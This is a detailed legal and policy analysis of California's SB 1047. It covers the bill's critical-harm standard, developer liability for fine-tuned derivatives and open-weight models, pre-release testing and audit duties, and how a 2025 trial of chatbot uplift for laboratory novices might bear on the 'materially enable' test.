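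The standard also had a gap for harm spread over many victims. A commenter on the same post asked about voice-cloning models, which criminals might use for frauds worth $500 million. Someone replied that such a model would probably cost too little to train to be covered. Even if it were covered, fraud by human criminals is not a weapons attack or a model acting on its own, and it would seldom be a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. That would leave only the open category, and a thousand unrelated frauds would hardly qualify as one grave harm to public safety.

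The complaints that the bill was too broad and that it was too narrow are both partly right, because its clauses differed so much. In a weapons case, a single piece of advice from a model could be enough to meet the standard. In a cyberattack that cost $2 billion, a model could have done much of the work without the harm qualifying, if it gave no precise instructions.

The public-information exclusion was better justified than its critics acknowledged. If a recipe is on a popular website, stopping one model from repeating it protects almost nobody and makes the model less useful to students and doctors. This reason is weaker when a model turns scattered public facts into a working plan.

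### Deterrence without many lawsuits

A law can change what companies do even if the state rarely sues and usually loses, because developers respond to what they think a court might decide. The standard's wording left them much to guess about.

Suppose a developer earns $300,000 a year from a service that answers detailed questions about poisons, mainly for toxicologists. Its lawyers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a court would read "materially enabled" broadly enough to cover such answers. They put the chance of a relevant attack at 1 per cent a year and the likely damages at $500 million. The expected cost is 10 per cent of 1 per cent of $500 million, or $500,000 a year, which is more than the service earns, so the developer closes it. The toxicologists lose a useful tool, even though the lawyers think there is a 90 per cent chance that a court would have found nothing wrong with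 it.

Andreessen Horowitz made a version of this argument. It accepted that lawsuits might clarify the bill over time, but expected a "chilling effect" in the meantime, when the development of AI mattered most. That clarification could have taken a very long time. Ordinary negligence law is fairly predictable because courts decide many cases about car crashes and falls on wet floors, but disasters on the scale SB 1047 covered are rare. The Attorney General could have sued for an injunction before any harm occurred, and such cases would have produced some rulings, but probably not many.

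Official guidance would have helped, but a cautious developer might have followed all of it, including any parts that made little sense for its model. Although the Government Operations Agency's advice was not binding, Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that courts often use such guidelines to decide what is reasonable, and Ball expected them to become rules in practice.

Uncertainty can also discourage safety testing. Miers warned that developers might test less, or avoid learning about weaknesses, because each one they found could later be evidence against them. The bill partly addressed this by having courts consider how rigorously a developer had investigated the risks, so deliberate ignorance would have counted against the developer. Andreessen Horowitz predicted that reports to the state would have the opposite problem, because lawyers would advise companies to list every conceivable danger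 until the lists were uninformative. The August amendments made this less likely by removing the threat of perjury charges, but a long list would still have been the safer choice.

The bill was meant to have some deterrent effect. Mowshowitz cites legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan's point that negligence law exists to discourage carelessness, and that writing the duty down can help even if it changes nothing else. Mowshowitz argued that the bill would slow AI substantially only if a developer wanted to release a model it could not make reasonably safe. That would be true if developers could tell exactly where the law drew the line, but if they couldn't, some would stop well short of it, as in the toxicology example.

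No one knows how many would have done so, because the veto came before the bill could affect anyone, and most of the predictions came from people with a stake in the result. Andreessen Horowitz claimed that even early start-ups routinely had training costs above $100 million, but its evidence was that many had raised that much from investors, not that they had spent it on computing for one model. Clearer wording might not have reassured everyone either. The bill gave officials no power to lower the $100 million threshold, but in an informal survey that Mowshowitz mentions, only about a quarter of people were confident of this.

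Anthropic had proposed one way to reduce the uncertainty. Ball read its letter to mean that a developer's liability after a disaster would depend largely on how its safety plan compared with those of its competitors, though he said others disputed this reading. Since the plans would be public, a company could have checked how its own compared before releasing anything. But if every company had a weak plan, none of them would have had much reason to write a better one. The final bill kept the comparison with competitors but did not make it decisive, which left developers less sure whether they would be liable.

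## Would a developer have answered for modified copies of its model?

The worry about liability for modified copies was strongest for open-weight models, because anyone can privately train a published model to stop refusing requests, and the developer may never find out. In *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, Brooks (2024) wrote that Meta's open model Llama 3 was downloaded over eight million times in a single month. Brooks was head of public policy at Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that Zoe Lofgren also worried that the bill might make original developers liable for downstream uses of open models.

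### What counted as a derivative

The California Legislature gave the name "covered model derivative" to four kinds of copy:

1. an unmodified copy;
2. a copy that someone has modified after training in a way unrelated to fine-tuning, for example by giving it access to new tools;
3. a copy that someone has fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, subject to a puzzling clause about cost;
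4. a copy combined with other software.

Fine-tuning that passed both thresholds, 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million, would have made the copy a new covered model and the fine-tuner its developer. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million, so someone who spent $20 million on fine-tuning would have missed the first threshold and had no duties. The $10 million threshold would have begun to matter only when computing became cheaper, which Mowshowitz expected by January 2027.

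One person also had to do the whole amount of fine-tuning. An open model may already have had an unknown amount of fine-tuning before its release, and the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* made clear that this earlier work would not count toward the next person's total. The overview relied on ordinary legal principles to catch people who deliberately split a fine-tuning run between them.

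The line between a derivative and a new model had moved several times. The spring text placed all requirements for a derivative on the original developer, according to *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, a commentary from that period. *Thoughts on SB 1047* criticized the bill for having no reasonable definition of where a derivative ended and a new model began. The 5 June version set the line at 25 per cent of the compute used to train the original model. Zvi Mowshowitz approved of this threshold in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* because anyone who used less compute than that had left most of the work to the original developer.

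Later in June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced the percentage with the fixed figure. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold rose only slightly, from 2.5 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25. For a model trained with five times as many operations, it fell from 1.25 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^25, so responsibility would have passed to a fine-tuner after much less additional training.

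The committee also closed a loophole in the 5 June print, which exempted derivatives from most of the bill's requirements but did not specify that a derivative had to belong to somebody else. A developer could have copied its own model onto different machines and claimed the copy was exempt.

### The $10 million puzzle

In August the drafters added the $10 million figure to two definitions. It makes sense in the definition of a covered model, where it adds a minimum cost to a minimum number of operations. But the definition of a derivative combines it with a maximum, so the fine-tuning must use no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million.

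If "which" refers to the computing power the fine-tuner used, a fine-tuned copy was a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. This would usually exclude the copies people worried about most, those stripped of their safeguards, because removing safeguards is usually cheap. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the category would have covered only copies whose fine-tuning cost between $10 million and $30 million. Once the price of 3 × 10^25 operations fell below $10 million, no fine-tuned copy would have qualified.

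The words could instead describe the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, an amount of computing that costs more than $10 million. On that reading, every fine-tune below the threshold is a derivative, however little it costs. The table compares the two readings. The first three rows use the price above, and the last shows the results if computing becomes five times cheaper.

| Fine-tuning run | If the cost is that of the run | If the cost describes the threshold |
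|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^21 operations, $5,000 | Not a derivative | Derivative |
| 1.5 × 10^25 operations, $15 million | Derivative | Derivative |
| 4 × 10^25 operations, $40 million | New covered model | New covered model |
| 4 × 10^25 operations, $8 million | Neither | Unclear |

The last run uses too much computing power to produce a derivative under the bill's plain wording, and it costs too little to create a new covered model. Nobody would have been responsible for the result as a model in its own right, unless a court had treated the computing and cost figures as a single test and required a run to meet both parts of it.

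The wording favours the first reading. The definition of a covered model uses the same phrase, plainly to mean the cost of the run in question. The clause also sets the price "at the start of fine-tuning", which suggests a particular run.

But it would have been very odd for a developer to answer for a copy on which a stranger had spent $15 million and not for one on which he had spent $5,000, since the second is much closer to what the developer made. The bill's history also favours the second reading. The June text had no cost clause, and Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm that summarised the bill in July, listed copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations without any minimum cost. Calvin's overview presented the $10 million figure as protection for people who fine-tune on a small budget, and did not suggest that it released the original developer. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section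 Summary* defined a derivative as a "copy of or modified version of" a covered model.

The drafters most likely copied the clause from one definition to the other without noticing its effect there. A court would probably have adopted the second reading, though a developer facing a large fine would have had a reasonable argument for the first.

Law firms seem to have missed the problem. Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024) described derivatives as copies "whether or not they have been modified", with no minimum cost. Pillsbury (2024) listed any fine-tuned covered model and mentioned neither the cost nor the computing figure. An article in the National Law Review gave both figures for covered models, then used that term for derivatives too. Inside Global Tech, Covington's blog, kept both figures but wrote that a fine-tuned derivative needed "at least" 3 × 10^25 operations, which turned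 the maximum into a minimum and made fine-tuned derivatives almost identical to new covered models. Davis Wright Tremaine repeated the clause nearly word for word without comment. A client would therefore have gathered from Gibson Dunn and Pillsbury that a $5,000 fine-tune counted, but from Covington that it did not.

### Could the original model still have enabled the harm?

The first reading would have protected the original developer less than it seems to, because critical harm also included harms that the covered model itself had materially enabled. Suppose someone spends $5,000 training a model to stop refusing requests, and the modified copy then explains to a terrorist group why its nerve agent keeps failing. All the chemistry the copy used came from the original training run, so a court could have found that the original model had materially enabled the attack, even if the copy was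 not a derivative.

The answer changes if the stranger supplies the dangerous information. Suppose a virologist fine-tunes a model on his own secret laboratory notes so that it can repeat them to his accomplices. A small free model could have done the same, so the covered model's contribution was probably not material. If the accomplices are novices and only a very capable model could have explained the notes to them, the developer has a much weaker defense.

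A court would have had another reason to reject the first reading, which would have distorted the public-information exclusion. That exclusion accepts only sources other than a covered model or a derivative, so a cheaply stripped copy that was neither would have counted as an acceptable source. Once such a copy was free online, the developer could have argued that any information available from it was public, and so escaped responsibility when its own model provided the same information.

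Responsibility for heavy fine-tuning was less settled than Wiener, the bill's author, suggested. He said that developers would not be liable if someone else had significantly fine-tuned their model, according to Transformer's *Wiener*, a news article from about the time the $100 million condition was added. MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) reported that in September he described the exception as covering someone who "tweaks" an open model into what is effectively a different one. A tweak would have fallen far short of the exception, since even someone who spent $9 million on fine-tuning would have had no duties.

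A fine-tuner who exceeded the thresholds became a developer, but no clause released the first developer from responsibility for harms that its own model had materially enabled. The first developer's safety protocol also had to address the possibility that someone would use the model to "create another covered model" in a dangerous way. Mowshowitz assumed that responsibility passed to the fine-tuner. The drafters probably intended that, and a court might well have read the bill that way.

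### Copies outside the developer's control

Some duties covered only the derivatives that a developer controlled, and others covered all of them.

| Duty | Derivatives covered |
|---|---|
| Protect against theft, misuse and unsafe modification | Controlled only |
| Be able to shut the model down | Controlled only |
| Report safety incidents | Controlled only |
| Test for risks under the safety protocol | All |
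| Take reasonable care over safeguards | All |
| Take reasonable care that actions and harms can be traced to the model | All |
| Withhold the model if the risk is unreasonable | All |

The bill did not define "control." According to the sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a developer that had released its weights did not control the copies other people used. It is harder to say whether a developer controls the copies if it licenses its weights to a cloud company but keeps a contractual right to have them deleted.

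The shutdown duty had alarmed open-source developers in particular. An earlier version tried to exempt models released under standard licences, but the California Chamber of Commerce found the wording needlessly difficult to interpret. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection responded by excluding derivatives outside the developer's control. It assured the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". Mowshowitz pointed out that this exempted open-weight developers from a rule that applied to everyone else. He also thought it left a real danger if a published model turned out to be harmful.

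The duties in the second half of the table would have mattered most at release. The release ban applied to the developer's own decisions, so a stranger who uploaded a copy stripped of its safeguards would not have put the developer in breach. But when deciding whether to publish, the developer would have had to consider what both the original model and its derivatives might do.

### How much fine-tuning was too much?

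In June, the committee noted that the original developer would have to guarantee that a model remained safe after fine-tuning with up to nearly a third of the compute originally used to train it. The committee commented, "It is not clear that this is possible."

The reason was that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to a leaked figure, while fine-tuning begins to change behaviour at roughly 200,000. Thirty per cent of 13 trillion is 3.9 trillion, so on those figures the developer would have answered for almost 20 million times as much fine-tuning as it takes to start changing the model. The limit was also very high in absolute terms, above Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 operations for the whole of GPT-4's training.

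A hundred examples might change a model's behaviour without making it dangerous, for instance by only making it more polite. The committee acknowledged that nobody yet knew how much fine-tuning would make a safe model unsafe, and proposed letting the state adjust the threshold from 2027 as evidence came in.

The August amendments limited that remedy. Officials could still have lowered the threshold for the number of operations, but not the $10 million threshold. On the broader reading of the cost clause, the original developer would therefore always have remained responsible for cheap fine-tunes. But a lower dollar threshold would have placed a developer's duties on people who spent less. At $5,000, for example, a hobbyist who spent more than that would have needed a written safety protocol and a yearly audit.

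### The open-weight objection and the exclusions

Brooks argued that the bill demanded guarantees no open-weight developer could give, but parts of his case do not fit the final text. He objected to the duty to prevent misuse and modification, which applied only to copies the developer controlled. He also compared the tracing duty to making a paper company monitor what its customers write. That duty required only reasonable care, "to the extent reasonably possible", and a developer may be able to do very little once it has published the weights.

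His main complaint was that a developer had to guarantee that nobody could use its model to cause $500 million in losses, even after sophisticated criminals had spent $10 million modifying it. The bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee, and one of his examples, fraud committed through messaging apps, was not normally a critical harm. But he was right that developers could be responsible for hostile modifications, and he understated how extensive those modifications could be. At 2024 computing prices, the original developer would have remained responsible until a fine-tuner had spent about $30 million, because the fine-tuner also had to reach 3 × 10^25 operations.

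The combined-software exclusion would have protected developers in some cases. If a gang adds an open model to its ransomware to answer victims' questions about payment, the ransomware is no more destructive than before, and the developer is not responsible for the damage. The exclusion would not have helped a developer whose stripped model was itself the source of the danger. It also had a drafting flaw. It mentioned only "a covered model" combined with other software, but the bill classed a copy combined with other software as a derivative. Read literally, the exclusion might never have applied to a stranger's copy, though a court would probably have avoided that result.

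The developer-conduct exclusion offered more protection. The sponsors gave the example of a bad actor who alters a safe model but gains nothing from it. The exclusion might also have protected a developer that published a model when equally capable weights were already free to download, because the attacker could have removed the safeguards from those instead. The first developer to publish weights at a new level of capability could not have made that argument.

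Neither exclusion would have excused a developer merely because someone else had modified the model. The best reply to Brooks is therefore the standard of care. Mowshowitz argued that a developer who cannot take reasonable care to build in safeguards has a problem with its plan, and should stop until it has fixed the problem. Before publishing, a careful developer could remove dangerous material from the training data and test what the model can do after cheap fine-tuning. If the model still posed an unreasonable risk, the developer would have had to withhold the weights.

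For such a model, the bill would in effect have banned open release, though none of its clauses mentioned open weights. A critic quoted by MLex thought that it could slow or even stop the release of open-source models, and Gibson Dunn also expected it to affect them. The immediate effect would have been small. According to *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, the only open model near the compute threshold in the spring of 2024 was a version of Llama 3 that Meta had not yet released. But the disadvantage to open-weight developers would have grown as open models grew. A company that kept its weights could have lawfully released the same dangerous model if it could reliably block the dangerous requests. It could also have corrected its safeguards after release if they failed, while an open-weight developer would have had to get them right before the first download.

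## What did the bill require developers to test and record before release?

Section 22603 of the bill set out the safety duties for every developer, whether or not it published its model's weights. Some duties applied before training, some before use or release, and some every year afterwards. No official had to approve a model at any stage. The developer ran the tests, judged the results and decided whether to release the model, and the state could check its work later.

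### Before training

The bill required the developer to write a safety and security protocol before training began. The protocol had to include a testing procedure that used "reasonable care to evaluate" whether the model and its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm.

The protocol also had to explain how the tests dealt with changes made after training, including fine-tuning, connecting the model to tools or data, building it into other software, and removing its safeguards. Testing only the version the company planned to sell would therefore not have been enough. A model that is fairly safe as a chatbot may not be safe once it is connected to a service that orders laboratory supplies.

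The bill required the tests to take safeguards into account "as appropriate", which would have depended on who could remove them. If a company runs a model on its own servers, its filters stay on when an attacker tries to misuse it, so a test with the filters on shows something about the real risk. The same test shows very little about the risk of an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its filters.

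Evaluators would also have had to consider whether the model could help modify models or create another covered model in a dangerous way. They would have needed to test its skill at AI research as well as at chemistry, biology and hacking.

The protocol's rules had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed them. A promise to "test thoroughly for biological risks" would be too vague, but a commitment to have two outside virologists each spend 40 hours testing the model would be specific enough, though 40 hours might be far too few.

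### Before use or release

The next set of duties applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything except training it, reasonably evaluating it or complying with the law. These duties covered internal use, so a company had to assess a new model before its engineers could write product code with it. The release ban had the same scope, although the June draft had banned only commercial or public use.

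The bill required developers to assess whether a model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. They also had to record the specific tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, and keep those records for as long as the model was available and for five years afterward.

Repeating the same test procedure can produce a different result. If 40 volunteers attempt a laboratory task with a model's help, another 40 will do somewhat better or worse. The bill also required developers to keep information about the tests but did not require them to keep the version of the model they had tested. If a company replaced the weights every month and deleted the old ones, nobody could have rerun the tests on the version it had released.

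The developer did not have to publish these records, which was sensible, because a full record of a biological weapons test would include the model's most dangerous answers. Oddly, the recording duty covered only the tests used in the capability assessment and not tests of safeguards, even though safeguard tests would often have decided whether release was lawful. Few developers would have relied on this gap, since a court judging their care would have looked at how well they documented their work.

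The developer then had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make the actions of the model and its derivatives traceable to that model or derivative. A company with its own servers could have kept logs of conversations and its agents' actions. Earlier drafts also required developers to trace harms to "any user responsible", but the June amendments removed those words. In September, Pillsbury still told clients that developers had to be able to trace harms to the user.

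### The release ban and the yearly checks

After these duties, the bill banned developers from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 5 June version had required developers only to "refrain" from releasing such a model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection looked up "refrain" in a dictionary and worried that it might require developers only to try their best, so it replaced the word with a plain prohibition.

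The ban covered making a model available, which probably included continuing to offer it after launch. If so, a company that discovered a serious new danger would have had to fix it or withdraw the model.

The bill required developers to re-examine their models' capabilities and their safeguards every year. A model can become more dangerous without changing, for instance if someone finds an easy way to stop it refusing requests. The legal risk could also fall if a method that had been available only from the model became public.

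The bill required an independent auditor to check each year, from January 2026, whether the developer was complying with section 22603. The auditor had to assess the company's internal controls and list any violations, but did not have to decide whether the model was dangerous. The state's binding rules for audits were not due until January 2027, so the first auditors would have had only general "best practices" to follow. The June draft would have required an accredited auditor to certify compliance before release, starting in 2028. The final version started audits two years earlier but no longer required them before release.

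The developer also had to send the Attorney General a signed statement within 30 days after first using or releasing the model, and then every year while the model remained in use. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign it. The statement had to cover:

- the nature and size of the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause or materially enable, and the result of the capability assessment;
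- the risk that the safety protocol would fail to prevent those harms even if the company followed it;
- how the signing officer had checked compliance, including the documents and tests relied on and contact details for any outside experts.

The second item would have been the most revealing, because a developer would have had to describe how its own precautions might fail. The bill exempted the protocol and the audit report from California's public records law, but not the statement, so a journalist might have been able to get a copy of the statement unless another exemption applied.

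### Two questions for evaluators

An evaluator would have had to judge whether the model was capable of materially enabling a critical harm and, separately, whether the risk remaining after safeguards was unreasonable.

| | Capability assessment | Release ban |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Is the model "reasonably capable" of it? | Is there an "unreasonable risk" that it will happen? |
| What it covers | The covered model | The covered model and its derivatives |
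| Safeguards | Not mentioned | Relevant, because they affect what will happen |
| Effect of a yes | The developer records and reports it | The developer may not use or release the model |

Suppose a company's experts switch off a model's safeguards and find that it can explain why a dangerous bacterium keeps dying in culture. This advice is not publicly available. The model is capable of materially enabling a critical harm, but the company may still be allowed to release it.

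The second question depends on estimates that no laboratory test can provide. Suppose the company expects ten groups a year to try to misuse the model in this way. It estimates that each group has a 2 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards and, if it does, a 5 per cent chance of carrying out a deadly attack that it could not otherwise have managed. The expected number of attacks is 10 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.01 a year, or one every hundred years on average.

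The bill did not specify whether that risk was reasonable. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defined an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable", which is circular. In negligence cases, courts usually weigh a danger against the burden of avoiding it, so they might have considered what doctors and researchers would lose if the company withheld the model. But a jury could easily have decided that one mass killing per century was too many for a single product, especially if several companies sold similar ones.

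"Reasonably capable" is also vague. It presumably excludes a model that gives one useful answer in 100,000 attempts if nobody could tell which answer was useful. It is less clear whether it includes a model that gains a capability only after a third party fine-tunes it. A cautious evaluator would have tested fine-tuned versions anyway, because the protocol's testing procedure and the release ban both covered derivatives.

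### Did the tests have to look wider than the ban?

The protocol's testing clause referred to "causing or enabling" a critical harm, while the capability assessment and the release ban referred to "causing or materially enabling" one. Read literally, this wording would have required developers to test for minor help that the ban did not cover.

The omission matters only when an attack uses two covered models and one of them gives only minor help, and it was probably a slip. The same clause contains another slip. It required the procedure to evaluate whether "both of the following are true": that the model poses an unreasonable risk, and that its derivatives do. Requiring both findings made sense in the June draft, where a developer had to show that neither was dangerous. When the drafters changed the test from showing safety to evaluating risk, they should have changed "both" to "either",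 because a model with dangerous derivatives is a problem even if the original is safe.

Even if the drafters had included "materially", tests would in practice have had to cover more than the ban did, because an evaluator can't tell whether a model's help is trivial without first finding out what help it gives. If a model corrects both the spelling and the temperature in a weapon recipe, a good evaluator would record both corrections and explain why only the temperature matters. The missing word would therefore have added little work for a competent evaluator, though it would have mattered more to a lawyer looking for a technical violation.

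### How certain did a developer have to be?

Each major revision of the bill required less certainty from developers. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as introduced in February, was the strictest version. It required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a positive safety determination, meaning it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, with a margin of safety. The tests in the developer's protocol had to meet the same standard and include fine-tuning by outside experts.

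It is hard to exclude a possibility by testing, even reasonably. Suppose 30 novices use a model to help them attempt a key step in making a weapon, and all fail. If the true success rate were 9.5 per cent, this would still happen about one time in twenty. Evaluators would need a much larger trial, or other evidence, to rule out a success rate of a few per cent.

On 5 June the California Legislature replaced this standard with "reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The February version had already used that phrase for the protocol as a whole. Later in June, the Assembly committee's amendments instead required the tests to give reasonable assurance that the model posed no unreasonable risk, so a very capable model with strong safeguards could pass.

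In August the drafters replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explained that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody can foresee every harm. The change was bigger than the similar wording suggests, because the standard now concerned how well a developer did its work rather than how confident the evidence allowed it to be. In the example of the 30 novices, the test would shift from whether their failure was reassuring enough to whether a careful company would have tested more people, or more skilled ones, given what was at stake.

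The ban on release still did not mention care, so on a literal reading, a developer who tested carefully but missed a danger could have broken it.

### Certifying a model before it existed

The positive safety determination was a problem because developers had to consider it before the model existed. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that a developer could not know whether a model qualified without training and testing it, but could not train it before knowing. The Chamber said this "effectively places developers in a perpetual catch-22" and prevented them from training frontier models at all.

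The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, explains that a developer that could not make a determination before training could still train the model if it put safeguards in place. It then had to test the finished model and could make the determination at that point. The Chamber was therefore wrong that developers could not train without a determination. In April, before the Chamber's complaint reached the Assembly committee, the California Legislature also made the early determination optional and renamed it a "limited duty exemption".

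A developer could also sometimes make the determination in advance by comparing a new model with an existing one. The new model qualified if it would score lower on all relevant benchmarks, and have no greater general ability, than an already exempt model or a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. A developer that got this wrong in good faith was protected if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the other requirements.

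But the comparison was useless for a model more powerful than any before it, the kind the bill was mainly meant to cover. The developer had to certify its prediction under penalty of perjury. The bill also banned training a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which meant developers had to judge a model before it existed, so the Chamber had a fair point about timing.

The Assembly committee also found the timing confusing, and it thought exemptions made little sense in a bill that treated models above a certain size as inherently risky. It removed both the limited duty exemption and the ban on starting training. Every developer of a covered model now had to write a protocol and assess the risks, which eliminated the supposed trap the Chamber had complained about. This was worse for developers of huge but plainly harmless models, such as one trained only on weather records, because they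 could no longer be exempted.

The committee's solution only partly fixed the problem, because the protocol still had to identify, before training, the specific tests that would give reasonable assurance. The August amendments instead required developers to set out only a testing procedure before training and to record the specific tests before release. Calvin explained that testing can be iterative, with one result suggesting the next test. An evaluator who discovers halfway through that a model is unusually good at planning experiments should be free to change the plan.

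### What an assessment file would have contained

Much of this work would have been familiar to the largest companies. The sponsors' *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* claimed that many frontier developers already tested their models' capabilities and had safety protocols. Still, a file that could stand up in court would have needed to follow the bill's own questions. It would probably have contained:

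- the exact version of the model tested, with its tools and settings, and preferably a stored copy of the weights;
- a realistic route to each kind of critical harm, describing the attackers' skills and money and the steps where they would need help;
- a baseline showing what the same people could do with public sources and with models too small to be covered;
- the questions or tasks, the number of attempts, the scoring rules and all the results, including those that looked bad for the developer;
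- results with the safeguards removed, after cheap fine-tuning, and with useful tools attached;
- results with the safeguards on, including serious attempts to get past them;
- separate written conclusions on capability and on the remaining risk, with the names of those who reached them and any disagreements;
- the measures for tracing the model's actions, and a plan for the next yearly review;
- the official guidance and industry practices that the developer had considered, with reasons for departing from any of them.

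The most important item to record, and one of the easiest to get wrong, would have been a baseline of what people could do without the model. Section 22603 did not explicitly require one, but the definition of critical harm was very hard to apply without it. A test showing only that a model could answer hard questions about viruses would have been little evidence of whether those answers materially enabled harm.

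Even excellent test records would have left a developer unsure how to apply the bill's standard. The bill did not specify how much a model had to improve someone's chances of causing harm for its contribution to be material. If 2 per cent of novices succeed without a model and 6 per cent succeed with it, the model has tripled their chances but helped only four people in a hundred, and a developer could not tell from the text whether that was material. The bill also did not specify how probable a harm had to be for the risk to be unreasonable, so people could disagree about whether one expected attack in a hundred years, or even one in ten thousand years, was an unreasonable risk.

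The bill also did not specify which tests developers had to run. The sponsors presented this flexibility as an advantage, and it would have let evaluators improve their methods without waiting for the legislature. But it meant that no test result would guarantee that a developer had done enough to comply. The Government Operations Agency's first guidance was not due until January 2027, and developers only had to consider it.

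## Could real test results have settled whether a model would "materially enable" a harm?

No court or official ever applied SB 1047's standard to a test result, so any application now is hypothetical. But the evidence is much better than it was in 2024. Researchers have since had novices work in a real laboratory with and without a model's help, and the British government has tested models by having them attack simulated computer networks. Nobody designed these tests for the bill, and each is more relevant to some parts of its definition of critical harm than to others.

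### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest and longest trial so far of whether chatbots help beginners do difficult laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

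The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and carried a gene that makes cells glow green. Participants received only safety training and a short course on using chatbots, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

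The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have either cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

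In an analysis they had not planned beforehand, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that a chatbot made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. The chatbot group also succeeded about six days sooner. For DNA assembly, the chatbots often recommended the wrong sequences and materials.

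### The internet group and the public-information exclusion

The internet group is a fair stand-in for the baseline in the public-information exclusion, which left out harms based on information an ordinary person could reasonably get without a covered model. Its members resembled ordinary people, or at least ordinary students. They could use search engines, textbooks, scientific papers and YouTube, but firewalls blocked chatbots and the AI summaries on search pages.

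But the researchers barred the internet group from using any model, whereas the bill's exclusion ruled out only covered models as public sources. The trial's models included some from OpenAI's GPT-4 series. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 itself took about a fifth of the computing power in the bill's threshold, so the bill would have treated a model of that size as a public source, like a textbook. Some of the model group's gain might therefore have come from what the bill counted as public information, although the public versions of these smaller models might have refused some questions that the trial's versions answered. The internet group also had less help than a real member of the public, because its members could read online forums but not post questions on them.

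A more basic difficulty is that the exclusion depended on whether information was available, while the trial measured whether people succeeded. Instructions for growing this kind of cell are easy to find, which is presumably why more than half of the internet group managed it. A model that raises the success rate by 13 percentage points probably does so by putting the steps in order for novices and answering their questions about a photograph of a particular dish of cells, rather than by revealing secret information. A judge who took "information" to mean the underlying facts would have applied the exclusion, but one who took it to mean the tailored answer, which was not on any website, would not have.

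Conversely, a trial might show no uplift even though the model gave a novice information that was not public. The model might tell him something that only a dozen specialists know, and he might still fail because his hands shake or he contaminates the sample.

### The doubled-risk rule

If someone carries out an attack after using a model, and no evidence survives of whether the attacker needed the model, a court might look at statistics. Federal judges have derived a rule for this from California law.

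In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1995), printed in the Environmental Law Reporter, two children born with incompletely developed limbs sued the maker of Bendectin, a morning sickness drug their mothers had taken. Judge Kozinski, of the federal appeals court that covers California, reasoned that the children had to show the drug more likely than not caused their injuries. If they relied on statistics alone, they had to show that it more than doubled the risk. Such defects occur in about one birth in a thousand even without the drug, so the rate among mothers who took it had to be above two in a thousand.

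Suppose 10 of 100 novices with internet access would succeed at a task, and a model makes success 1.4 times as likely. With the model's help, 14 would succeed, including the 10 who would have succeeded without it. The chance that any one of the 14 would have failed without the model is therefore 4 in 14, or 29 per cent. In general, if a model makes success r times as likely, this chance is (r − 1)/r, which is above 50 per cent only when r is above two.

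| Result from Hong and colleagues | Ratio | Chance that the model made the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cells, as observed | 1.25 | 20% |
| Three core tasks, pooled estimate | 1.32 | 24% |
| Typical task, pooled estimate | 1.4 | 29% |
| Typical task, upper limit | 2.62 | 62% |

The developer would have won on the central estimates but lost at the upper limit. A rough calculation from the published interval gives about a 13 per cent chance that the true ratio is above two, so the state could not have proved its case with this trial alone.

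The formula assumes that a model never ruins an attempt that would otherwise have worked. Newer evidence makes that doubtful. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports an analysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND, which found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. Suppose that bad advice ruined three of the ten attempts that would have succeeded without a model. If 14 people with models still succeeded, seven of them needed the model, so the chance that any one of the 14 needed it is 50 per cent rather than 29, even though the totals are the same.

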